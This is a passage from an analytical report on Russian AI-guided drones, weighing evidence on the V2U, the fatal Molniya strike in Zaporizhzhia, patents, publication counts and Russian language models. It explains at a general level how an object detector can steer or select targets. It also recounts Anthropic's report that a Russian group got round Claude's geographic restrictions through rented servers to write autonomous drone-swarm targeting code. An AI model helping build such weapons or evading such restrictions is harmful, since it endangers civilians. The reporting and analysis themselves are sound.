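For example, a drone 300 metres up, with a camera that points straight down and has a 60-degree field of view, would see about 350 metres of ground from side to side. If a crossroads appears a tenth of the picture's width from its place in the stored image, the drone is about 35 metres off course and can correct its position. The calculation depends on the height, which may be why the V2U carries a downward-facing laser rangefinder. Beskrestnov suggested that the drone could also use the laser to match the rise and fall of the ground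 against a stored profile.

HUR presented this as an assumption, but the parts fit it well. HUR also took the drone's single satellite-navigation module as a sign that Russia was moving away from satellite navigation. The single module is weaker evidence, because small, cheap drones often have only one anyway. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* (June 2025) describes autonomous navigation as perhaps the most interesting part of the design, because it makes the drone much less vulnerable to jamming. It also warns that machine vision can fail where fighting has changed how the ground looks.

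### How an object detector works, and who chooses

To find something in the area it has flown to, the drone needs an object detector, a neural network that marks and names things in a picture. Beskrestnov said in September 2026 that the Russians use the fifth version of YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of free detectors popular with hobbyists and companies. The Russian state broadcaster RT took the remark from the Ukrainian outlet Strana and reported it to Russian readers.

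YOLO processes the whole picture in one pass and outputs boxes, each with a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The program discards boxes below a chosen score and merges those that overlap. To use this for guidance, a programmer only has to add a routine that keeps one box in the middle of the picture while the drone flies towards the object in it.

The same detector can support terminal guidance, in which an operator picks a box on a screen and the drone follows it, or autonomous target selection, in which the program picks the box with the highest score and attacks. The difference may be a few lines of code, which can't be seen in a photograph of a circuit board.

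Software that picks its own targets is easy to build but hard to make reliable. A detector that checks ten pictures a second will check 6,000 in a ten-minute search. If it raises a false alarm on one picture in a thousand, it will report about six targets that are not there. These numbers are invented, and errors in successive pictures are not independent, but the example shows why a designer might have a person choose the place and let the software search only for the last few seconds.

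HUR claimed outright that the V2U could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence", but the parts list it published does not establish this. A pilot can also fly the drone using its camera feed, sent over the Ukrainian mobile network, so a person may have chosen the target in any particular attack. Calibre Defence found it difficult to assess how useful the autonomous targeting was because outsiders did not know what the developers had trained the software to attack. It thought armoured vehicles would be quite easy to recognise because little else on a battlefield looks like them. But both armies now drive to the front in ordinary cars and vans, which a drone would struggle to distinguish from civilian vehicles.

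Beskrestnov reported the best-known V2U attack on 24 May 2025. He said that seven of the drones had formed a circle over Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, and then dived at people and cars in the market, near a branch of Nova Poshta, Ukraine's main parcel company. He also said that coloured markings on the wings helped the drones recognise each other. Long War Journal offers two explanations if the drones did choose these targets: the software could not reliably tell civilian targets from military ones, or somebody had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets. The public account also does not rule out that an operator watching over the mobile link chose the market.

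### The Shahed MS001 and the revolution that had not arrived

In mid-2025 a Ukrainian major general, Vladyslav Klochkov, wrote that the MS001, a new version of the Iranian-designed Shahed, did not carry coordinates but thought for itself. He listed a Jetson Orin and a thermal camera among its parts, but also a satellite-navigation receiver with an antenna that resists jamming, which a drone that doesn't use coordinates would seem not to need. A safer reading is that the MS001 could process video on board, perhaps to navigate or to correct its aim at the end of a flight, which would still be a change from earlier Shaheds.

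On 2 June 2025, a week before HUR's announcement, the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither army was using AI drones at scale. Its assessment covered the V2U, though not by name, describing a drone with a Jetson module, coloured wings and visual navigation that reportedly chose its own targets and needed no operator to approve the strike. The institute repeated Beskrestnov's figure of 30 to 50 launches a day but treated the flights as tests, in groups of two to six.

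The institute calls narrower tasks, such as holding a lock on a target, "machine learning" and reserves "AI" for abilities such as selecting targets. This division is unusual, because a drone that picks its own targets with a neural network also uses machine learning. The institute found that both armies were developing navigation and terminal guidance quickly but were still testing autonomous target selection.

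The institute's evidence about obstacles came mostly from Ukrainian manufacturers. One, after almost two years of tests, called the technology "raw" and said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target from 500 metres. Both armies had meanwhile put more effort into drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which defeats jamming without AI. Russian engineers presumably met the same problems, but the institute had less evidence about them. It could describe one Russian product, the Tyuvik light attack drone, from its makers' statements. They advertised that it strikes by itself after an operator has picked the target, which is a more modest ability than Ukrainians were reporting in a drone that nobody had advertised.

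The institute also expected that the two armies might start using these drones for specific tasks, such as striking particular types of target, before the software could handle a whole battlefield. A year later, Ukrainian officials described something much like this in Zaporizhzhia.

### The Molniya strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya ("Lightning") is a cheap fixed-wing attack drone that Russia makes in large numbers. Earlier models had an antenna for the operator's signal, which made them vulnerable to jamming. Ukrainian officials say that in May 2026 Russia began tests over the city of Zaporizhzhia of a version that flies without an operator.

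Reports of the new version appeared before anyone had died in such an attack. Around the end of June, Beskrestnov wrote that a Molniya had hit a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board. On 3 July, Litnarovych (2026), in *Russia's Cheap Molniya Drone Is Learning to Strike Without Being Steered*, quoted his forecast that navigation, target acquisition and the attack "will become fully autonomous". The same day, Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, stated that Russia had begun mass-deploying an autonomous version. These early dates show that Ukrainian officials did not invent the autonomous Molniya afterwards to explain a tragedy.

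On 6 July Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One exploded nearby and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that software had chosen the drone's final target. Its account drew on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that had examined the wreckage. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, lists the evidence item by item in its summary, *NYT* (2026).

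| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator | Nobody was steering them by radio | Whether they chose a target or flew to a preset point |
| The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none gave off radio signals | Nobody was watching live video from them by radio, and they were not exchanging radio messages | How the drones had divided up the targets, if they had |
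| Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and cameras | The drones could process video on board | Whether the program navigated, held a lock or chose the target |
| One module held readable images of the terrain | The drone could navigate by sight | Anything about its target |
| The readable code showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack | Somebody had prepared it to find targets by type | How often it was right, and what it would do if it found nothing |

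The Times also mentioned that Russia launched the drones in waves. This is consistent with weapons that need no pilots, but armies have attacked in waves with every kind of drone.

The missing antennas persuaded many people, and they are good evidence against remote control by radio. A fibre-optic drone would also have no control antenna and give off no signals, but it would need a spool of cable. Investigators could hardly have missed a spool, and none of the accounts mentions one. A more serious alternative is a preset flight, since a drone can follow a programmed route into a building without an operator or AI. The camera, computer and terrain images make the navigation more sophisticated, but the drone could still be heading for a point that a person had marked on a map.

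The code is the most important item because only it bears directly on target selection. If the Ukrainian experts described it correctly, the Molniya had a list of things to attack, and with no radio link nobody could have approved its choice during the flight. That meets the definition of autonomous target selection, although operators had already done most of the choosing by sending the drone to a particular petrol station. The software, trained on objects such as propane tanks, only had to find a tank there.

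Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. He is right about the last step, but people made the earlier decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

The drone also missed. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below. The headline of Katola (2026), *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, is easy to misread, because the software did not select those three people, or anyone else, as a target. As far as the accounts show, they died because the drone could not get round a building. This does not excuse the people who launched it. The attack showed that Russia was willing to use autonomous target selection in a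 city, but not that the technology worked.

### What the public has not seen

Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two AI-equipped drones that had failed to explode, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. But Meduza noticed that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The explosion may have left pieces too small to show much.

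It is also not entirely clear which module held the readable files. Meduza says it came from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware writes of modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones. About six drones flew together, so a module from the attack could have come from one of the others. The drones probably all carried the same software, but this is an assumption.

All the wreckage and the description of the code came through the Ukrainian side. Nvidia provided the only outside check. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the company confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its Jetson Orin. Nvidia could not confirm where the Ukrainians had found it or what software it was running. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote the study of Russian command software, called the strike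 the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians. Her judgement carries weight because she knows the field, but it is not additional physical evidence.

A sceptic could still accept the main points with fair confidence. The modules cost a few hundred dollars, so the hardware would be easy to fake, but the story has been consistent since before the strike and fits what HUR had found in the V2U a year earlier. The public evidence for visual navigation is strong. The evidence that the drone selected its own target is good but second-hand, and it would be much stronger if the Ukrainian investigators let an outside programmer examine a copy of the module's files.

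### Beskrestnov and the encrypted drives

In a September 2026 interview, Beskrestnov said that most of the data he finds on downed drones is encrypted, although the Times had reported that the modules from Zaporizhzhia were unencrypted.

Both statements can be true, because he was talking about recovered drones in general, while the Times described a few modules from one city. But if most modules are encrypted, the readable ones are an unusual sample and can't be assumed to represent the whole programme. They may come from early tests, before the files were routinely encrypted, or from a careless workshop. The encrypted drones may have better software or much simpler software.

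In the files he could read, Beskrestnov saw the names of objects that the network recognised, including "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive". He concluded that Russia had a network trained to seek and attack chosen targets. The list alone shows only that the network can label these objects. A railway, for instance, is more useful as a landmark than as a target. Beskrestnov himself said that a drone could be told to find a railway, follow it until it came to a train, and hit the locomotive. That would be much freer target selection than looking for a tank at a known petrol station. He described this as possible, and the quoted passage does not cite a case of a drone doing it.

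He also said that the V2U's drive had grown from 128 gigabytes to two, three and sometimes four terabytes, and concluded that its neural networks were growing too. That probably doesn't follow, because the largest standard version of the detector he named takes up less than 200 megabytes. Even the old drive could have held hundreds of copies.

Terrain images take up far more room. At half a metre per pixel, an image of one square kilometre has four million pixels and takes up about 12 megabytes in uncompressed colour. The old drive could hold about 10,000 square kilometres of these images, and four terabytes could hold more than 300,000, about half of Ukraine. The bigger drives may contain sharper or more varied maps, or leave space for recorded video. They could also simply be what the supplier had in stock.

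Recorded video would be relevant to Beskrestnov's long-standing argument that Russia uses the flights to train its neural networks. Calibre Defence pointed out in 2025 that this works only if the data get back to Russia. A drone that blows up destroys its recordings. The V2U could send some pictures back over a mobile network, but a Molniya without an antenna could not.

Beskrestnov also said that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by the weapon in his hands. This is plausible at close range, but from 100 metres, through a camera with a 60-degree view, a metre-long rifle would cover only five or six pixels of the 640-pixel-wide image this detector normally uses. The drone would need a narrower lens or a higher-resolution image, or would have to fly very close. Beskrestnov's detailed observations of parts and files deserve more trust than his estimates of what the software can do with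 them.

### What the ministers said

On 29 June 2026, a week before the strike, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told Russian war correspondents at a meeting that drones used AI mainly for image recognition with automatic target lock and for navigation. Vesti quoted him at some length. He added that neural networks needed training, and that the army was collecting data for this in all its groupings.

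This statement was restrained compared with the arms-show speeches of 2024. Automatic target lock usually means terminal guidance. The Russian phrase could be stretched to include software that also selects the target initially, and the word "mainly" allows for experiments. But Belousov did not say that Russian drones chose their own targets, although by Ukrainian accounts his forces had been testing such drones since May.

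News outlets reported even this modest claim differently. Vedomosti, a business daily, and Zvezda, the defence ministry's channel, reported it as a statement about drones, while Vesti presented it in a headline as a statement about air defence. Belousov did mention air defence, but later in the quotation, when discussing one of seven projects, with results due by November.

Deputy Minister Yunus-bek Yevkurov spoke on 28 August, four days after the Times published its report, while inspecting a training exercise in the Nizhny Novgorod region. RIA Novosti's *ВС России наращивают применение FPV-дронов с элементами ИИ, заявил Евкуров* (2026) ("Russian forces are increasing their use of FPV drones with elements of AI, Yevkurov says") quotes him on FPV interceptors, which are drones that destroy other drones, and on modules that lock onto a target, follow it and hit it. An interceptor's target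 is usually a single object against the sky, which is far easier to find than a propane tank in a city, and attacking it carries less risk for people on the ground.

Within a day, Sputnik, the news agency's foreign-language sister outlet, had turned a statement that sounds like terminal guidance in Russian into a claim of autonomous target selection in Arabic and Chinese. Its Arabic service wrote that Russia was expanding the use of drones that could spot and destroy targets independently. Its Chinese service wrote that the AI modules could find and strike targets by themselves, and mentioned the interceptors in the text but not in the headline.

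One reason for caution is that RIA Novosti's quotation has three gaps, and Yevkurov may have said something stronger in the missing words. The ministry released a video of his remarks, so a Russian speaker could quickly settle the matter. In the printed parts, he did not mention the Molniya or Zaporizhzhia. He also said that the main thing was still the human factor, meaning the training of the crews, which is an odd message if the ministry wanted to boast of drones that needed no crews.

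The ministers' reasons for saying less than the wreckage suggests are unknown. They may have wanted to protect a trial, or to avoid admitting that software had helped pick targets in a city. The system may also have been too unreliable to boast about. The ministry did not avoid the subject in general. On 23 July, less than three weeks after the strike, Zvezda reported on a display near Moscow where soldiers showed Yevkurov what the headline called the newest drones with AI.

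### A Ukrainian warning as Russian advertising

Russian media found a way to advertise the autonomous drones without any help from the ministry. They quoted the enemy.

On 1 July, Life.ru, a news site that the Russian digital ministry helps to fund, turned Beskrestnov's post about the Molniya without an antenna into an article about the Russian defence industry's progress. The headline was about how wretched Beskrestnov felt.

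RT followed with an article on 4 September, after Beskrestnov's longer interview. Its headline quotes an expert as saying that Russia has been using such technologies for a long time, and the article says that Ukraine has acknowledged the superiority of Russian drones. RT was fairly honest in its choice of quotations, keeping his remark about encryption and his comment that the YOLO model was rather old. But it inflated his main point. Beskrestnov is quoted as saying that the Russians have overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks on board drones. RT's opening sentence says that Russia has overtaken Ukraine "significantly" in the use of AI in drones generally, which would include a good deal of software that he was not discussing.

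Beskrestnov warns Ukrainians about Russian technology for a living, and a warning works better if it is alarming, so he was not admitting anything against his interests. RT's readers were no doubt meant to take his statement as an admission by an opponent, which is usually strong evidence. His words were then used in Moscow as evidence of Russian success. Media on both sides now carried the same claim, all quoting him.

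### What Ukraine gains from publicity

HUR publishes its teardowns on a website called War & Sanctions, and one purpose, as the name suggests, is to support sanctions. It identified two Russian and two Chinese companies involved in supplying and assembling parts for the V2U. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia but cannot track every one through resellers. Ukrainian authorities say about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. An American chip in a "killer robot" gets more attention in Washington than a Chinese motor in an ordinary drone, even if Russia needs the motor just as much.

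This gives HUR a reason to stress the AI, but it does not always do so. On 12 August 2026 it announced that a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, contained a Jetson Orin, and said only that the find might indicate the use of AI, a more careful claim than it made about the V2U. The markings showed that the module dated from March 2025, long after the export bans, which is relevant to sanctions regardless of what the software does.

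Reports about these drones can also serve commercial interests. sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026) reports that Ukrainian units shot down the first AI-equipped Molniyas in late June, and names the two interceptor models they used, both made by General Cherry. The shoot-downs may well have happened as described, but reports of a drone that jammers cannot stop also help General Cherry sell interceptors.

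Ukraine is developing the same kind of weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, no deaths from those attacks had been reported by late August. Ukraine can more easily defend such a programme, and ask allies to pay for it, if Russia did so first.

However, once the Ukrainians said they could read the modules from Zaporizhzhia, the Russians had every reason to encrypt the next batch, so an intelligence service that cared only about secrets would have kept quiet. Ukraine's interests are more likely to have affected the choice of words, such as "mass" and "fully autonomous", than the list of parts, because too many people have handled the parts for the list to be easy to falsify.

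### How many are flying

There are no reliable totals. For the V2U, the best public figure is still Beskrestnov's estimate of 30 to 50 flights a day across three areas of the front in May 2025. If that rate held for a whole month, it would mean 900 to 1,500 drones, but he did not say how he had counted. In June, Long War Journal wrote that the Russians were reportedly using the drone more often.

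There is no estimate of how many Molniyas are autonomous. In the first days of July 2026, Zakharchenko wrote of mass deployment, though Ukrainian units had shot down their first examples only the week before. The Times was still calling the system experimental at the end of August. Russia makes so many ordinary Molniyas that fitting computers to even a small share could produce a large number of autonomous ones, but that share is unknown.

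Counting these drones is unusually hard. They may not emit the radio signals that Ukrainian receivers use to detect many other drones, and when one explodes as intended, it usually destroys the computer that would identify it. Both problems lead to undercounting. Observers may also overcount by assuming that a drone with no visible antenna has AI when it is only following a preset route.

The three kinds of autonomy have also reached different stages. Meduza writes that machine vision had until then been used at scale only for terminal guidance. If HUR is right about the V2U, visual navigation has been used in the field for well over a year. Autonomous target selection has been tried in the field, with deadly results in at least one case, but no public evidence shows how often it finds the right target. It would help if HUR published how many of the Molniyas it has recovered contain a Jetson,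 and how many it has examined in all.

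## Tracing developers through patents, papers and account records

Wreckage rarely shows who wrote a drone's software, but patents and scientific papers name people, and companies that run AI models keep records of what their customers ask for. People write most of this material for patent examiners, other researchers or a chatbot, so it should contain less boasting than a speech at an arms show. Anisimov was franker about the Uran-9 in his conference paper than his ministry was, for much the same reason.

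### Molfar's two trails

In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), the technology site AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian group of open-source investigators, try to identify who is developing such weapons. They begin with a scientist and a businessman.

Dmitry Gavrilov, a scientist at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, spoke in 2022 about cameras for drones, real-time image processing and navigation without GPS. Molfar reports that in the following years he was named as an author on patents for automatically recognising military vehicles, searching for objects by their images and guiding aircraft.

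Anyone can check the patents. A list of promising inventions from Rospatent, the Russian patent office, gives each patent's number, owner and description, and the inventors' full names, including patronymics. These details help because Dmitry Gavrilov is a common name. If the patronymic matches and the patent's owner is connected with the institute, the inventor is very likely the man who spoke in 2022.

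The change of subject is also informative. Cameras and navigation without GPS are as useful to surveyors as to armies, but a method for recognising military vehicles has few civilian uses. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, found that Russian strategies mostly present drones and AI in civilian or dual-use terms.

The institute also has close contacts with arms makers. *“Aerokitties” Fly in Swarms*, from the independent science site T-invariant, lists four partners of the institute's drone degree programme and links all of them to the war. One is Kronstadt, which makes the Orion strike drone. These contacts make it plausible that a researcher at the institute does military work, but they do not show that any of these firms uses Gavrilov's methods.

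A patent shows that somebody wanted to protect a method and had worked it out well enough to describe it. Examiners check that the method is new, but they do not test it on a drone. Russian law provides for secret patents on inventions that contain state secrets, so an open patent on recognising military vehicles probably describes something that nobody thought worth classifying.

A patent on recognition also doesn't establish who decides to fire. Molfar cites Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, who argued in 2025 that this can be unclear even when a human has the final say. The operator chooses among targets that the software has already picked. If the software works quickly, the operator has less time to check each target and may just trust the software.

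Some patents also serve as advertising. In March 2026 TASS publicised one from the Moscow Higher Combined Arms Command School for a tracked ground robot controlled by a neural network. The headline of www1.ru's *Ministry of Defense Patents Ground Drone with Neural Network* (2026) adds that the robot can work without an operator under electronic warfare. According to the article, however, the robot returns to its starting point when jamming cuts the link, which interrupts its task. Many hobby drones have the same safety feature. Reliable return would still be an improvement on the Uran-9, which lost contact with its operators for long periods in Syria.

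Molfar reports that Alexei Florov, co-founder of the drone maker Albatross, told the Russian defence ministry in 2023 about talks with AI developer Stanislav Ashmanov's team on a guidance system for FPV drones. The study's introduction does not explain how Molfar obtained this message. Firms don't normally publish what they write to a defence ministry, so it probably came from a leak or a hack. Outsiders can't look it up as they can a patent.

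Even if the message is genuine, Florov was a supplier telling a likely customer about a deal he hoped to make, and such talks often fail. FPV drones are also short-range weapons, while the study covers long-range ones. The message is decent evidence that a Russian manufacturer wanted automated guidance in 2023, but it does little to show where the software in a cruise missile came from.

#### From the people to the weapons

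Molfar also describes the hardware. Steering by pictures of the ground is an old idea, which American Tomahawk missiles used in the 1980s. The Russian Kh-101 cruise missile does it with a processor of that period, in a control unit that weighs about 20 kilograms. According to Molfar, a module called Susanin now does the same job with a computer the size of a credit card, in the Molniya and in two drones of the Geran family. (It is an odd name for a navigation aid, since Russians remember Ivan Susanin for leading Polish soldiers astray in a forest.)

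Finding and classifying targets takes a more powerful computer, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin. Here Molfar's account agrees with the physical evidence. HUR has found the Orin in the V2U and the S-71M missile. In the same month as the study, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reported it in several types of strike weapon.

Molfar is less consistent about target selection. The subtitle describes new drones and cruise missiles that search for and choose targets by themselves, but the summary below it puts this in the future tense. Further down, Molfar attributes the reports of such weapons to Ukrainian intelligence, so on the most important question it starts from the same source as everyone else. Connecting Gavrilov's patents with a weapon would require comparing the patented method with the code on a recovered module.

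Molfar argues that even a 25 per cent error rate would hardly matter, because the weapons are cheap and numerous. If the errors were independent, at least one of three drones would be correct more than 98 per cent of the time. But drones with the same software will tend to mistake the same decoy for a target. A drone that makes an error also still explodes somewhere, as one did beside an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia.

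### The Claude accounts

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had a much closer view of one group of developers. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group in Russia that used Claude to write software for a swarm of FPV attack drones. The group, which called the project DronDoc or Serafim, wanted drones that would coordinate with each other, recognise targets and steer towards them. It designed the software so that it could select targets, including people, and command detonation without a human decision.

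The developers trained a recognition program on combat footage from Ukraine, dividing the targets into "enemy" and "friendly". They repeatedly used the same point in the Donetsk region as their demonstration target. That makes it hard to believe the project was an academic exercise.

Anthropic found the group during internal investigations into suspected weapons development. It does not say what first drew its attention to these users, but it may have been account data and content that its safeguards had flagged, which it mentions in a Chinese case in the same report. The Russians bypassed Anthropic's geographic restrictions by routing their traffic through rented commercial servers. They opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the drone project in mid-May.

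Investigators linked nine accounts to the group. Eight were used only for ordinary freelance work and one for the weapon. Anthropic judges that the group was a small freelance team with civilian and military jobs, not a state body. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) mentions the nine accounts but omits what the eight were used for, so a reader could easily imagine a much bigger operation. The article's lead photograph shows a Lancet launcher, which is unrelated to the case.

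#### How far the project had got

The developers had tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards connected to the simulation, a kind of test in which no drone flies. Working code existed, so the project was well beyond an announcement, but Anthropic does not describe a finished drone.

The report also doesn't mention a test flight. In another case, it says that a group in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test seemed to have failed. If the Russian group had crashed a drone, it might well have also asked Claude what went wrong. A successful flight is harder to rule out, because the developers would have had less to ask about.

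It is also unclear how well the software worked. Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a program that learned the labels "enemy" and "friendly" from old footage may mislabel vehicles seen from the air. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group presumably kept the code, because Claude had saved it in the developers' own files. They could have continued with another model.

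#### Who was behind it

Anthropic sees ties between the group and a regional university that has a federal research centre associated with the Russian Academy of Sciences. It names neither the university nor the people. The Academy has hundreds of institutes, so outsiders cannot trace the group as they can trace Gavrilov.

The developers claimed funding from the defence ministry, the Advanced Research Foundation (the state body behind the Marker robot) and the National Technology Initiative, a state programme for new technologies. Anthropic could not verify this. The foundation and the Initiative do fund similar work. www1.ru's *Drones begin to be equipped with computer vision technologies* (2026) quotes the head of the foundation's AI centre on its support for computer vision in drones, including an algorithm for hitting moving targets without satellite correction. ITMO News, a St Petersburg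 university's news service, reports that the Initiative's fund provided 168 million roubles for a drone-vision system.

These grants make the claim plausible, but they went to other projects or to developers whom nobody has publicly connected with the swarm. Freelancers also have good reason to mention impressive backers. A line about state funding in a draft proposal may describe money they had received or hoped to get.

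Anthropic is not neutral either, because a report on banned accounts makes the company look vigilant and its models look powerful. But publishing it also meant admitting that its product had helped write software meant to kill people without a human decision, which is awkward for an AI company. The general account seems trustworthy, though nobody outside the company can check it against the original sessions.

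#### What other accounts revealed

Two other Russian cases in the report also show what people write when they don't expect the public to read it. In one, a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau wanted to buy German magnetometers through a Chinese distributor. The emails to suppliers described the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, but the briefings to the manager's director said the aim was to get round European export controls, which few officials would admit publicly.

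Hackers whose methods and targets resembled those of Russian state espionage broke into the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. They also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out how the product was built. This is evidence of what Russian intelligence wanted, but it does not show that the stolen software reached a Russian drone maker.

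Account records cover only developers who used a company's service and were caught. A more careful team could run an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. One Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report was already running his own or his employer's model on an internal network while also using Claude. The records also contain little about projects that began before AI models were good at this kind of engineering. In an interview carried in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said much of that improvement came in the past year.

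### Counting papers

Researchers use patents and account records to trace individual developers. To compare whole countries, they often count scientific papers, since a paper shows that its writers understood a technique well enough to publish on it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has done this for Russia twice.

In *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, Konaev and Dunham (2020) searched Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of scholarly work, for English-language AI papers with at least one author at a Russian institution. Analysts disagree about what counts as AI, so Konaev and Dunham identified the papers with an automated method, based on how a large preprint repository classifies its papers, instead of picking keywords by hand. They found 7,095 Russian papers, compared with 271,464 American and 262,112 Chinese ones.

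| Field | American papers for each Russian one | Chinese papers for each Russian one |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-related fields | 38 | 37 |
| Machine learning | 58 | 36 |
| Algorithms | 34 | 46 |
| Computer vision | 42 | 64 |

The gap in computer vision research is striking because the Lancet's target lock and the V2U's navigation depend on computer vision, and Russia was using both within a few years. Publication counts are a poor guide to what an army can field, because it can put a free object detector on a bought computer without leading in research.

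Russia's output grew more than sixfold over the period, with the sharpest jump in 2015, from 673 papers to 1,003. Part of the growth was a response to government policy. From 2013 the universities in Project 5–100, a programme meant to put five of them among the world's top hundred, concentrated on publishing in international journals. The 2019 AI strategy then set a goal of significantly increasing papers and citations by 2024. When a government rewards publication, researchers will write more papers whether or not they are doing more research, so paper counts also reflect, to some extent, a wish to impress.

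Konaev and Dunham also ranked institutions by number of papers. The Russian Academy of Sciences came first with 1,530, and Gavrilov's institute was fifth with 303. They were surprised to find only a few from ITMO, the St Petersburg university that had Russia's highest-ranked computer science programme. ITMO later joined the drone-vision project that the National Technology Initiative's fund paid for. They found no papers from Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that they call the pivotal commercial actor in Russian AI.

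Military work is the biggest gap. Researchers are barred from publishing state secrets, and a 2015 investigation by *Nature* found that the Federal Security Service was vetting papers at Moscow State University even when they had no obvious military significance. University officials denied it. Konaev and Dunham quote a deputy defence minister as saying that the ministry had 388 research institutions, 279 of them in military schools, and that most of those were working on AI, robotics or related subjects. English-language journals barely cover this military research, which includes work at the school with the homeward-bound robot.

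#### Testing the partnership with China

China and Russia officially declared 2020 and 2021 years of scientific and technological cooperation, with AI among the priorities. CSET's second study, *Headline or Trend Line?* (2021), compared such declarations with joint papers and private investment.

Chinese and Russian researchers wrote 296 English-language AI papers together between 2010 and 2019, about 2 per cent of Russia's output and less than 0.1 per cent of China's. They wrote 14 times as many in 2019 as in 2010, but given the total, the 2010 figure cannot have been more than 19. American and Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129 times as many joint papers as Chinese and Russian researchers did, and 52 times as many as American and Russian researchers did. Russians therefore wrote about two and a half times as many AI papers with Americans as with the Chinese, their declared partners.

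Investment was similarly modest. CSET found 12 deals worth $879 million between 2016 and 2019, and five more whose value was not public. Annual investment peaked at $517 million in 2017 and fell to $80 million in 2019. There were no disclosed deals in 2020, the first of the two official years of cooperation, though the pandemic may have contributed. By January 2021, that year's total had already passed $300 million. With so few deals, a single large one can reverse the trend. Most of the money went from Russia to China.

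The two counts were a fair test of the announcements, because anyone who took the announcements at face value would have expected more than the counts showed. Neither covered government contracts, secret military work or Chinese components, so the electronics later found in the V2U would not have appeared in them. CSET warned that its figures captured only parts of the relationship.

CSET's totals also depend heavily on the method. If 296 papers were about 2 per cent of Russia's output, that output was roughly 15,000 papers, about twice what Konaev and Dunham found for a period only one year shorter. One extra year can hardly explain the difference, so the two studies probably used different databases or definitions. That choice matters little when the gap with the United States is nearly forty to one, but it could easily make Russian research appear to double or hide a real doubling.

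Both sets of publication figures end before the invasion of Ukraine and the collapse of research partnerships that followed, so Russians may no longer write more papers with Americans than with Chinese colleagues. The 2020 search cannot be repeated exactly because Microsoft closed its academic database at the end of 2021. Researchers who want to measure the effect of the war will therefore have to recount the earlier years as well.

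## Russian language models and the claim of independence

Outsiders can test Russia's language models, which they can't do with a command system or a drone that is still flying. Anyone with enough hardware can run the open-weight models. Others are available only as online services, so testers can prompt them but can't inspect their weights.

The two main developers are Sber, as the state-controlled bank Sberbank now calls itself, and Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. Sber released its latest model, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой* ("Sber has released an AI monster with 708 billion parameters. Anyone can take it"), describes it as a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 41 billion of its 708 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Each specialised layer uses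 eight networks selected from 256 small ones, plus one that is always on. The model can process about a million tokens at once, and its licence lets anyone use, change or sell it.

In October 2025, Yandex announced its current family of models in *Alice, what's new?* (2025). The main one is Alice AI LLM. According to the *Yandex* entry in LLM Reference, an online catalogue of models, the company's newest model as of mid-October 2026 was Alice AI LLM Flash, released in May. The catalogue's *Alice AI LLM* entry lists the main model's weights as unreleased.

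Both companies belong to the AI Alliance, a Russian industry body. Alexander Vedyakhin, who chairs its supervisory board and is a senior executive at Sberbank, says its members together "form the main foundation of Russia's sovereign AI". He gives Yandex's models as an example. He is claiming both that the models are good and that they are Russia's own.

### A month behind DeepSeek

Dmitry Solntsev, who heads Sberbank's Siberian division, made the boldest recent claim about quality. On 29 October 2026 he told a forum in Novosibirsk that GigaChat was only a month behind the latest version of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese open-weight model, and that the gap had originally been a year. Век's *GigaChat отстаёт от DeepSeek всего на месяц заявил президент Сибирского банка Сбербанка* (2026) also reports his remark that investment in AI is tens of times lower in Russia than in the United States and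 China, which, if true, would make a one-month gap remarkable.

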